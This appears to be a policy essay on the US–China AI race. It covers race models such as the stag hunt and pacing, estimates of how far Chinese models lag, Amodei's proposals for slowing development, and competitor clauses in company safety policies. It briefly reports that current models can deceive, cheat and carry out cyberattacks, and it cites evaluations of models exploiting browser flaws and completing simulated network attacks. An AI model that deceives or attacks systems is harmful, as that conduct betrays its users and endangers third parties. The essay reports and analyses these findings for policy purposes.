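In this model, the risk is always lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is just behind it, gains a reason to skimp on precautions. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the parameters. With two teams, e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the risk is 78 per cent if teams know only their own capability and 67 per cent if they know everyone's. The danger of information also depends on the rule that the highest score always wins. In models where a small lead improves a team's chances but doesn't guarantee a win, knowing everyone's capability is usually less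 dangerous than knowing only one's own.

Adding teams raises the risk when all capabilities are public or all are unknown. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams raises the risk if μ is low but reduces it if μ is high. Ding cites this result in ChinAI when he doubts that a large lead is safer.

This result supports him only weakly, because it concerns the number of competitors and not the size of a lead. The effect is also small where it helps his case. At e = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3 per cent to about 1.3 per cent, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more opponents. At μ = 1, the same change raises the risk from 56 to 72 per cent. In the version where capabilities are public, a larger lead makes the leader safer, as Anthropic says, if enmity stays the same.

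A newer model gives a similar result for the number of companies. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that companies shift towards speed when an industry's fixed resources are split among more of them.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Politicians argue more about whether a country should race at all than about how careful it should be if it does. People who favour racing often describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the case for racing this way in order to dispute it. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, made this kind of argument when it warned that a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

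A race can also be modeled as a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag if both wait for it, but either can leave and catch a hare alone. Each will wait if he trusts the other to wait. Similarly, mutual restraint is stable if each country trusts the other to hold back, but a country that expects its rival to race will race too.

A simple illustration, with invented values, shows what separates the two games. Suppose mutual restraint is worth b to a country, winning the race is worth 1, losing it is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −C. Let p be the risk that racing ends in catastrophe. A country that races against a restrained rival gets (1 − p) − pC on average, which is better than b only if

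p < (1 − b)/(1 + C).

With b = 0.6 and C = 5, the threshold is about 7 per cent. The table shows one country's payoffs above and below this threshold. If both race, each has the same chance of winning and the total risk is still p.

| Risk p | This country's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Hold back | 0.60 | −0.25 |
| 5% | Race | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| 10% | Hold back | 0.60 | −0.50 |
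| 10% | Race | 0.40 | −0.05 |

At a risk of 5 per cent, racing is better whatever the rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 10 per cent, holding back is better if the rival also holds back, so the game is a stag hunt. Two governments that differ only in their estimates of the risk could therefore disagree about whether to race.

The countries may also have different thresholds. If Chinese leaders think that mutual restraint would leave them permanently in second place, as Salib argues, it might be worth only 0.2 to them. Their threshold would then be about 13 per cent. At a risk of 10 per cent, China would race even if it were certain that America would hold back. A deal that gave China a larger share of the benefits might change that, but more trust wouldn't.

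Some company leaders talk as if they were in a stag hunt, where each company would prefer to pause if the others did. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that all his competitors would pause too, and he answered "I think so" (Fudenberg and Koh 2026, *Racing to Ruin*). Amodei agreed but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company would want its competitors to pause so that it could race ahead alone, but such a company would also have reason to answer as Hassabis did.

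Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, study two countries that can either race towards superintelligence or pause. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. At that level of risk, the simple formula above already gives a stag hunt if a catastrophe is more than about 1.7 times as bad as winning is good. Their own model has four possible outcomes:

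- If a catastrophe would be bad enough, both countries pause whatever the other does.
- If it matters less to them and they are nearly level, both race.
- In some cases between these, they are in a stag hunt.
- If one country is ahead, it may pause for safety while the laggard takes its chance to overtake.

Pausing becomes rational in more cases when winning brings a smaller advantage, or when countries are less sure that anyone can build superintelligence.

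The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The paper concedes that there seems to be little room for a moratorium at present, but argues that people increasingly see AI as dangerous. Much of its evidence consists of open letters and opinion polls, including one in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. The model depends on how Trump and Xi judge the danger, and letters and polls are weak evidence of that.

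*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes, much more bleakly, that if winning brings a large enough advantage, players will race however terrible the shared catastrophe would be. In the payoff table, a country whose rival races faces the same risk of catastrophe whether or not it joins in, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect its choice. But this holds only if a second racer adds little danger. In the 10 per cent example, a country would do better to hold back, even while its rival raced, if joining the race would raise the total risk above about 18 per cent.

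### Desperate laggards and shared safety research

In the 2013 model, only the winner's precautions matter, and the laggard never deploys anything. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary working paper, drops that assumption. In its model, two countries gradually learn more about a dangerous technology. In each round, either can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker and safer version, or wait. The laggard can also cause a disaster, or even win.

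A laggard with no real chance of winning waits. If the laggard is closer and very hostile to the leader, it may gamble on deploying a version it barely understands, since it is likely to lose otherwise. Catching up makes it more careful, because it can then get the same performance from a technology it understands better. A tie is therefore safer than a gap when hostility is high and the laggard's technology is good enough to win. If either condition fails, a gap is usually safer. The leader may also deploy early to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

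This complicates the case for a longer American lead. Chinese labs are close enough behind to look like capable laggards, and the two governments distrust each other. A slightly longer lead might make China more reckless, while a much longer one might make it give up. The model can't show which effect a lead of 12 to 24 months would have. Stafford and colleagues suggest that other countries could make such a race safer by helping the laggard catch up or the leader get further ahead, but they think reducing the enmity may be more effective.

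Their other surprising result is that safety research can make a disaster more likely. Making a technology safer lowers the risk of each attempt to use it, but it can also lead countries to deploy something they had previously considered too dangerous. In one example with low enmity, both countries always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt has less than about a 17 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Above that level the laggard can reasonably wait, and above about 20 per cent the leader can too. An improvement that cut the risk per attempt from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore raise the overall chance of a disaster.

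Fully autonomous weapons could follow this pattern. Major military powers have not fielded them because they fear horrific mistakes, and a modest improvement in safety might convince governments that the weapons were safe enough. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety findings until they can reduce the danger substantially, or should focus on making a less powerful version safe.

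This argument for secrecy is weaker, however, between the United States and China. Highly hostile countries may be ready to deploy their most powerful technology anyway, so making it safer is more likely to reduce the total risk. The worry about sharing applies most to moderately friendly rivals.

### Slowing down when the rival can see it

Countries and companies in a real race can watch their rivals and change their minds. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can adjust their speed at any moment, from a complete pause (0) to full speed (1). Safety research advances at a constant speed g, which is slower than full speed. Once the leading company's models get ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits, and this risk doesn't fall as the gap grows.

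A company's profits grow at rate α as its own models improve and shrink at rate β as its rival's models improve. The result depends on λ, a single number that summarises how dangerous it is to keep racing.

| Danger λ | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| Between the two limits | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

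With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up to g = 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes pacing possible at much lower levels of danger, because a company that keeps to a safe speed gives up less growth.

The middle range resembles a stag hunt. In one example, a leader whose rival always races gets a payoff of 0.3396 if it slows down and 0.3448 if it races, so it races, although the difference is only about 1.5 per cent. If the rival were willing to pace once it had caught up, the same slowdown would begin a permanently safe period that both companies prefer.

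In the pacing outcome, the leader slows down while the follower continues at full speed until the two are level, and then they pace together. Amodei wants the United States to pace and keep its lead. The model has no export controls, so its leader can't hold the follower back, but the result supports Salib's view that a laggard won't agree to stay behind. If safety research is already too far behind, the leader would lose so much by waiting for it to catch up that it never stops racing.

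In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) describe a different bargain, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. This bargain can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, but when the rewards for being first are high, it works only if the gap between the rivals is within a certain range.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. If companies see each other's models only after a delay L, a company that cheats can build up an extra lead of L(1 − g) before anyone notices. With g = 0.5 and a delay of six months, that equals three months of full-speed work. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see a use for outside evaluators who can report on models before release. Information seems to have the opposite effect in the 2013 model, but teams in that model choose their precautions once and can't respond to what a rival does later, so they can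 use information only to judge how much they need to skimp. When a race continues over time, companies can also use information to punish cheating, and the fear of punishment discourages it.

More openness doesn't always help. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two companies that can each stop permanently, but neither knows whether the other would ever stop. With little trust, both race until disaster strikes, while with moderate trust they might stop immediately or race to disaster. Detecting more quickly that a company has stopped can at first make this worse, because each is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. Stopping first becomes safe again only when detection is fast enough.

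### Rival companies, mistaken beliefs and ambitious leaders

Most of these models have two players, either two companies or two countries, but the real race has competing companies inside competing countries. The 2013 formula can be extended to cover this. Suppose the leading American company is ahead of its Chinese rival by 0.4, with enmity of 0.5, and ahead of another American company by only 0.05, with enmity of 0.1. The leader could choose a safety level of 0.8 if it faced only the Chinese rival, but the American rival limits it to 0.5. Doubling the lead over China would not raise that limit, so a rule that binds both American companies could help more than additional chip controls.

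Real developers also act on beliefs about their rivals that may be wrong. If a leader with a true lead of 0.2 thinks it is only 0.1 ahead, and enmity is 0.5, it will choose a safety level of 0.2, although its true lead would allow 0.4. Stafford and colleagues recall that the physicists who built the first atomic bomb worried it might ignite the atmosphere. Fear of a German bomb was one reason for taking such risks. Exaggerated warnings about Chinese progress, such as Altman's 2017 claim about a secret "Manhattan Project", can therefore make American developers less careful even if China is far behind.

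The 2013 model also gives an optimistic picture of what leaders do with a lead. Its leader uses all of any extra lead for safety because a working AI is worth the same no matter how soon it arrives or how powerful it is. Real companies earn more from better AI, so they may use the extra time to make their AI more capable. Fudenberg and Koh's model includes this incentive, and its companies race even from a tie when the danger is low enough. But those companies care only about their own profits. They would find it easier to slow down if they also counted the harm that a disaster would do to everyone else.

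## How far ahead American developers are, and how much slowing that allows

How much the United States would lose by slowing down depends on how far ahead American developers are when the slowdown starts. Most estimates from 2026 put them four to nine months ahead of their Chinese rivals. The estimates cover different models and abilities, so the low and high ones can both be right.

### Measurements of the gap

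Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, into one score per model. For each day since 2023, it took the best Chinese model's score and calculated how long ago an American model had first beaten that score. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average through the end of 2025. The gap reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model finally overtook GPT-4, and it never fell below four months.

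*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) gives a shorter and more recent estimate for open-weight models. Between January and late May 2026, the best of them were four months behind the best closed models on average. This was a lenient test, because the researchers counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one unless the closed one was better by a statistically significant margin. When they required the open model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months. The average difference in score was eight points on Epoch AI's index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

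*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates that leading open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also has models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has few such simulations.

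CAISI, the American government's testing office, evaluates models on science, mathematics and programming as well as hacking. CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, but DeepSeek's own results put it level with models only two months old. Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. On three mathematics contests, V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 per cent, close to the best American model. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite programs in another language, it scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Developers can't train a model on unpublished questions, so the PortBench result is better evidence of general ability.

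In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model equal to GPT-5.2 overall, a lag of six months, and equal to Opus 4.6 at hacking. The hacking result matches the British one, even though CAISI might welcome a large gap. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, responded to its 2025 study of DeepSeek by declaring that "American AI dominates", according to NIST, CAISI's parent agency.

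Kimi K3, which impressed American developers that month, did worse than the newest American models on cyber tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a network attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so about half the time. Still, it completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, which only closed models had done in earlier tests.

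Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that by October, open-weight models lagged by six to seven months in hacking ability, and that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 was the best of them. The highest recent estimate, a projection in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, is that the gap could reach nine months now that Washington has restricted rented chips and American labs have made distillation harder.

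| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models, 2023–2025 | 7 months on average |
| Edwards and Emberson | Best open-weight and closed models, January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall ability, July 2026 | About 6 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
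| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Tom's Hardware | Projection for Chinese models, late 2026 | Up to 9 months |

### Why the numbers differ

The open-weight lag is how far open models trail closed ones, while the national lag is how far China trails the United States. The two are similar because Chinese labs release most of their best models openly and the leading American labs don't. If Meta released the world's best open-weight model, the open-weight lag would shrink but the national lag would stay the same. If Chinese labs stopped releasing their best models openly, the open-weight lag could grow while China caught up. Some already sell access to a closed model, as Alibaba does with Qwen3-Max.

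Both measures date a model from its release, which probably understates the American lead. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in-house for months, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly, so ChinaTalk adds two months to the lead. None of the tests can detect a model that a lab has trained in secret for an army.

Scores can also make a gap look smaller than it is. In October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence reported that the best Chinese model was 3 per cent behind on the LiveBench test, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). A difference in scores doesn't convert into a lead in months, and scores bunch together when most models can answer most of the questions. Rankings also change fast. Kimi K3 fell from third in the world to ninth within two months, as newer American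 models came out, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

Chinese developers do much better on cost. AISI found that tasks which both DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 always solved cost $0.28 each with V4 Pro and $12.50 with Opus. Customers with such tasks, including criminals, have little reason to pay for a frontier model. A model half a year behind the frontier can still be dangerous. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks, before users received the fixes, for about $1,000 each.

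Adoption is a separate contest. Chan describes Chinese programmes for putting AI into factories, hospitals and government offices, where last year's model may be good enough. The Astral Codex Ten blog essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes the Chinese strategy as accepting weaker models for about ten years and compensating with wider use. Slowing frontier development would hurt the United States little in this contest, because American companies could keep installing the models they already have.

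### Spending a lead

A lead gives a country time to work on safety. Suppose that American and Chinese developers improve at the same steady speed, with the Americans L months ahead. If the Americans stop completely, China catches up after L months. If they continue at half speed, China catches up after 2L months, but the Americans make only L months' progress in that time, so they are still delayed by L months. A leader that slows down alone can therefore delay its own progress by the length of its lead before its rival catches up, however much it slows down.

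In his September essay, Amodei wrote that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time for safety work. A six-month lead would allow half of a one-year delay or a quarter of a two-year delay. The 12-to-24-month lead in Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* would cover both, though with nothing to spare. A country that also wanted to stay three months ahead throughout, for example, could slow down by three months less. Amodei wants the slowdown now, however, and the United States can't yet use a lead it hopes to have in 2028.

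A single company can slow down for even less time than American developers as a group before losing its lead. Anthropic has postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called this "very substantial" because the leading American labs are usually at most a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to twelve months. Six weeks is a quarter of a six-month lead over China and half of a three-month lead over an American competitor.

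### If Chinese labs slow down too

The calculation assumes that Chinese labs would keep up their speed if American labs slowed down, but they would probably slow down too, because they learn so much from American models. ChinaTalk compares them to a cyclist riding close behind another to save energy. They save effort through distillation, and also by waiting until someone else has proved that an expensive technique works or until a costly training dataset gets cheaper.

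Suppose American labs lead by L months, and each month they delay also delays Chinese labs by a fraction d of a month. American labs can then delay by a total of L/(1 − d) months, rather than L, before Chinese labs catch up.

| American lead | Share of the slowdown that Chinese labs also suffer | American delay before China draws level |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | None | 6 months |
| 6 months | Half | 12 months |
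| 6 months | Three-quarters | 24 months |
| 12 months | None | 12 months |
| 12 months | Half | 24 months |

Nobody has measured how much of an American slowdown would carry over to Chinese labs, but a rough estimate is possible. According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress calculated that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese labs, which should put them about 13 months ahead. It estimated that Chinese labs make up about six and a half of those months through distillation. If Chinese labs close half the gap by following American ones, then about half of a slowdown might carry over to them too. A lead of six and a half months would then allow a delay of about 13 months, the low end of what Amodei wants.

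Stopping distillation altogether would add little to that total. The lead would grow to about 13 months, but Chinese labs would no longer slow down when American labs did, so the delay the lead allows would still be about 13 months. Distillation will also be hard to stop. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data that copiers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, but it expects copiers to find ways around them. Labs can hide a model's reasoning, but a customer still sees which files it edits and which tests it runs, and can train another model on those actions.

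How American labs slow down also affects how much of their lead they keep. ChinaTalk thinks that limiting the computing power or automated research they may use would take away part of the lead but probably not all of it. Each step up in ability takes several times as much computing power as the last, so halving their computing power would shorten the lead by less than half. If a 16-fold advantage gives a 13-month lead, each halving shortens it by a little over three months. Astral Codex Ten equates a tenfold advantage with one to two years, so each halving would shorten the lead by about three and a half to seven months. ChinaTalk also considers longer safety testing before release. This might preserve the gap or even widen it, since Chinese labs would get new models to learn from later, but it would not slow progress inside the American labs.

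All of this assumes steady progress. If AI starts speeding up its own development, a lab six months behind at today's pace could catch up in much less than six months. An American slowdown would be most useful at that point, but it would also be riskiest then if Chinese labs could automate their research without following another lab's work.

### The employees' letter and the September essay

Pacing became prominent in July 2026 with "Pacing the Frontier", a petition in which more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government to help create the means of slowing frontier AI. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, which favours tight chip controls, took the request seriously but did not fully endorse it. They agree that developers are moving quickly towards fully automated AI research, but are less sure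 how much this would speed up progress or how dangerous it would be. They propose setting danger thresholds in advance. The government would wait until developers crossed one before pressing them to move staff and chips from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading existing AI. They also want America to have a longer lead over China, which would give it more time and a stronger position in negotiations.

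Amodei borrowed the petition's title for his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that September. He argued that a slowdown would have been pointless in 2023, because models were too weak to show the faults that researchers most needed to study. He compared it to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so developers can now learn a great deal from them. He made clear that he did not want anyone to stop training models, and proposed three steps, which need not happen in strict order:

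1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Banks sometimes work under a similar system, with government supervisors in their offices.
2. Developers in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some of these agreements are legally difficult, presumably under competition law.
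3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can check compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed itself to the first step. China limits the plan at the second step. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei as writing that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead". Amodei therefore wanted to keep the lead "as large as possible", to give democracies room to slow down.

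Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Chinese models have trailed on every general measure for a year, but Americans keep worrying that some other Chinese advantage might soon make up for it. Qian argues that many of these worries come from confusing Chinese ambitions with achievements, and that "get ahead first" could become a permanent excuse for not regulating. The arithmetic above gives a partial answer, since a planned delay requires a lead of about the same length, or less if Chinese labs slow down too. But Amodei's essay gives no figure, so his condition could justify more chip controls indefinitely without ever triggering a slowdown.

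### The replies

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all expressed support soon after the essay appeared, according to Alberto, and Altman promised that OpenAI would let in independent evaluators too. In one respect these commitments were easy to make, because none of the three had to slow down unless the others did. Google has not slowed down. It released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, Freedom Bunker reported.

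Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Beijing was not receptive either. The state-run Global Times accused Amodei of trying to hold back Chinese AI and keep China out of global governance of the technology. Alberto thinks the plan need not endanger the Western lead because China is too far behind. That is plausible for a delay of a few months, but the measurements don't support it for one of two years.

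### The November sequel

On 30 November, Amodei published a second part that turned the plan into an outline for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) summarises its five principles:

- Companies assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally.
- Independent testers examine models, and the government can block those it considers unsafe.
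- Evaluators work inside the companies with access like that of employees.
- A new frontier model has to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before a company uses it to develop its successors.
- Companies have to meet safety thresholds before they advance their models further.

The waiting period is the most specific of these. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it would keep AI research from accelerating out of control and give people time to study each model. A qualified agency could extend it. Anthropic already applies a 14-day waiting period to its own frontier models, except for safety research. It is also withholding new frontier models from general release until it can better detect misuse. The six-week training delay will last longer if Anthropic's security and safety work is not far enough along by January.

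By a rough calculation, a company that produced two new frontier models a year and lost the full 60 to 90 days of the waiting period each time would fall four to six months further behind its own schedule every year. A six-month lead over an unrestricted rival would then last 12 to 18 months. The actual delay would be shorter because researchers could keep working with the previous model while they waited, but it would grow if each new model were much better at research than the last.

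According to the newsletter writer Zvi, Amodei answers the objection about China by saying that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei asks Congress to pass the three chip bills that Anthropic already supports. He also welcomes the incident hotline that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September, but he wants to slow down without waiting for an agreement that binds China.

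### Too much or too little

Critics who fear letting China take the lead doubt that Beijing would copy an American speed limit. Freedom Bunker wrote sarcastically that it was sure China would do the same. An American delay of a year or two would use up the whole lead unless Chinese labs also slowed considerably. The objection is much weaker against a delay of six weeks, or against a waiting period that Congress could shorten if Chinese models came closer.

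Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei writes at length about making AI safe but doesn't discuss the officials who would have the power to switch it off. This worry is reasonable after the June 2026 order that made Anthropic shut down two of its models. Le Pogam also expects the large labs, which can afford many lawyers, to write the rules and keep everyone else out.

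The accusation that pacing serves the leading companies is hard to reconcile with the fear that it helps China. If slowing down lets Chinese labs catch up, Anthropic and OpenAI lose the advantage that lets them charge more. Pacing would protect them only if something else held their competitors back. Amodei also wants stricter chip controls and measures against distillation, and with those in place, a common limit on the pace of development could preserve the companies' current ranking. Anthropic's own six-week delay is some evidence against a purely commercial motive, since American rivals could use that time to overtake it.

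Other critics think the plan is far too weak. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Zvi supports most of the five principles but doubts that they would constrain a company that wanted to evade them, because a developer could write a risk report that satisfies the law and reveals little. He adds that labs have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

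Zvi also thinks that the American lead is larger than Amodei says, and that fear of China is a poor reason to rule out a pause. Amodei also rejects a pause because of AI's benefits and because he believes developers can build it safely. Zvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if China and everyone else joined it. If he would, his disagreement with people who want to stop is mostly about whether such a deal is possible. If he wouldn't, China is not his main reason for continuing.

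## How the China argument enters company safety rules and lobbying

Most frontier developers publish a safety policy that lists the dangerous abilities they test for and the precautions they will take if a model has one. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) counted thirteen organisations with such policies. At least six of them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, judged their own risks partly by comparison with competitors' models. A company could therefore take fewer precautions because a rival does. The clauses that allow this cover competitors in general, so China affects them only when a Chinese developer meets their conditions.

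### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Many readers took this as a promise to pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

Anthropic's safety rules had always included an exception, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2023 the company reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as "a clearly bad actor" racing towards an imminent global catastrophe. In October 2024 it widened the exception to cover any developer that was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent precautions. Anthropic would then also urge the US government to regulate. This would be much more useful against an American rival than a Chinese one, which Washington cannot regulate.

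In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the pledge. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the pledge because of a dilemma it expected but did not yet face. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) kept the concession that July.

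Williams and Freund give another reason, which would apply even without a foreign rival. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very costly precautions or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to admit it.

Three commitments in the new policy depend on competitors. Two concern "highly capable" models, which under the July definition could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost or roughly double the pace of AI progress.

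| What Anthropic has to believe | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and no competitor soon will | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
| A competitor has a significantly better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

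Anthropic's nearest competitors are American and, by Amodei's account, usually at most a few months away. Chinese labs are further behind, so a model from OpenAI or Google would probably release Anthropic from the first commitment before a Chinese model did. But a single careless lab, which could be Chinese, is enough to cancel the second commitment. Anthropic doesn't define "soon", so it would have to decide for itself whether a lab six months behind counts.

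China matters more directly to the rules on theft. Anthropic used to promise that, once its models became dangerous enough, its security would be able to stop a foreign state from stealing them. It now only recommends this standard, known as RAND Security Level 4, to the industry as a whole. The protections it still promises unconditionally were not designed to stop threats such as an employee working for a foreign government. This is awkward for a company that wants the US government to keep chips and frontier models out of Chinese hands. Anthropic has at least started ambitious security research, which it listed in April among the goals it had met.

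Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy, accepts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to prefer honesty about the limits to a promise nobody would keep. They still worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also argue that a company that blames its rivals' behaviour for its own limits should campaign harder for laws that bind everyone.

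The written policy was a poor predictor of what Anthropic did next. Within months of dropping the pledge, it held back Mythos, and by November it had delayed training its next model. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. Amodei wrote in his November essay that the company would stop if it ever believed that nobody could build AI safely. This is stronger than anything in the three commitments, but it is a chief executive's assurance, and he can change his mind without asking the board to amend a policy.

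### The clauses at OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI introduced its clause in April 2025. In the public summary, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". Fortune (2025) reported that the line drew immediate criticism.

The full text in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is wider in one respect, since it also covers a rival that has developed such a system without releasing it. The system must have reached one of OpenAI's two danger ratings, High or Critical, in an area such as biological weapons or hacking. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, and may then lower its own safeguards in that area only if it meets all of these conditions:

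- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards stronger than the rival's and shares information to prove it.

OpenAI is not known to have used the clause, and its promise to announce any use makes secret use less likely. But competitors also influence its ordinary decisions, because its internal safety advisers consider the risk that other companies' models already pose when judging whether a model's safeguards are good enough. OpenAI does not promise to announce how much this affected their judgment.

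In routine decisions about whether a model is safe enough to release, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) lets reviewers consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. Google reasons that if similar models have few safeguards, releasing another probably adds little risk. It applies this reasoning to misuse, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, but does not list it among the grounds for releasing a model that could automate AI research. Google may also accept weaker protection against theft if it matches what others apply to similar models. Unlike OpenAI, Google doesn't promise to announce such decisions or to remain safer than the developers it compares itself with.

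According to Williams and colleagues, Meta defines danger by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and a model reaches the "critical" threshold only if the catastrophe would not happen without that model. If a competitor's model could do the same damage, Meta's would presumably fall below the threshold. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the test.

| Company | Condition | Names China? | Known use |
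|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Delays depend on its lead or on competitors' precautions | No, any relevant competitor | Dropped its general pledge in February 2026; said in July that the feared situation had not arisen |
| OpenAI | A rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | No, any frontier developer | None known |
| Google | Similar public models have few safeguards | No, any public model | Part of ordinary reviews, so use may not be visible |
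| Meta | A catastrophe would be possible without Meta's model | No, any alternative | Unclear |

Chinese open-weight models are the most likely to meet Google's and Meta's conditions, because users can try to remove their safeguards. Testers can also check what they can do, which is harder with a competitor's closed model. But tests in 2026 mostly put the Chinese models four to nine months behind the frontier. They may therefore justify weaker safeguards on an older or smaller American model, but not on the newest one, which can do things that no Chinese model can.

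Even a correct comparison may lead a company to the wrong decision. Williams and colleagues point out that some harms grow with the number of users, so a second careless company with millions of customers adds risk even if the first is equally careless. People can also combine two models to do something that neither could do alone. If several companies have such clauses, one company lowering its standards might lead the rest to do the same. Williams and colleagues doubt that an airline could persuade a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

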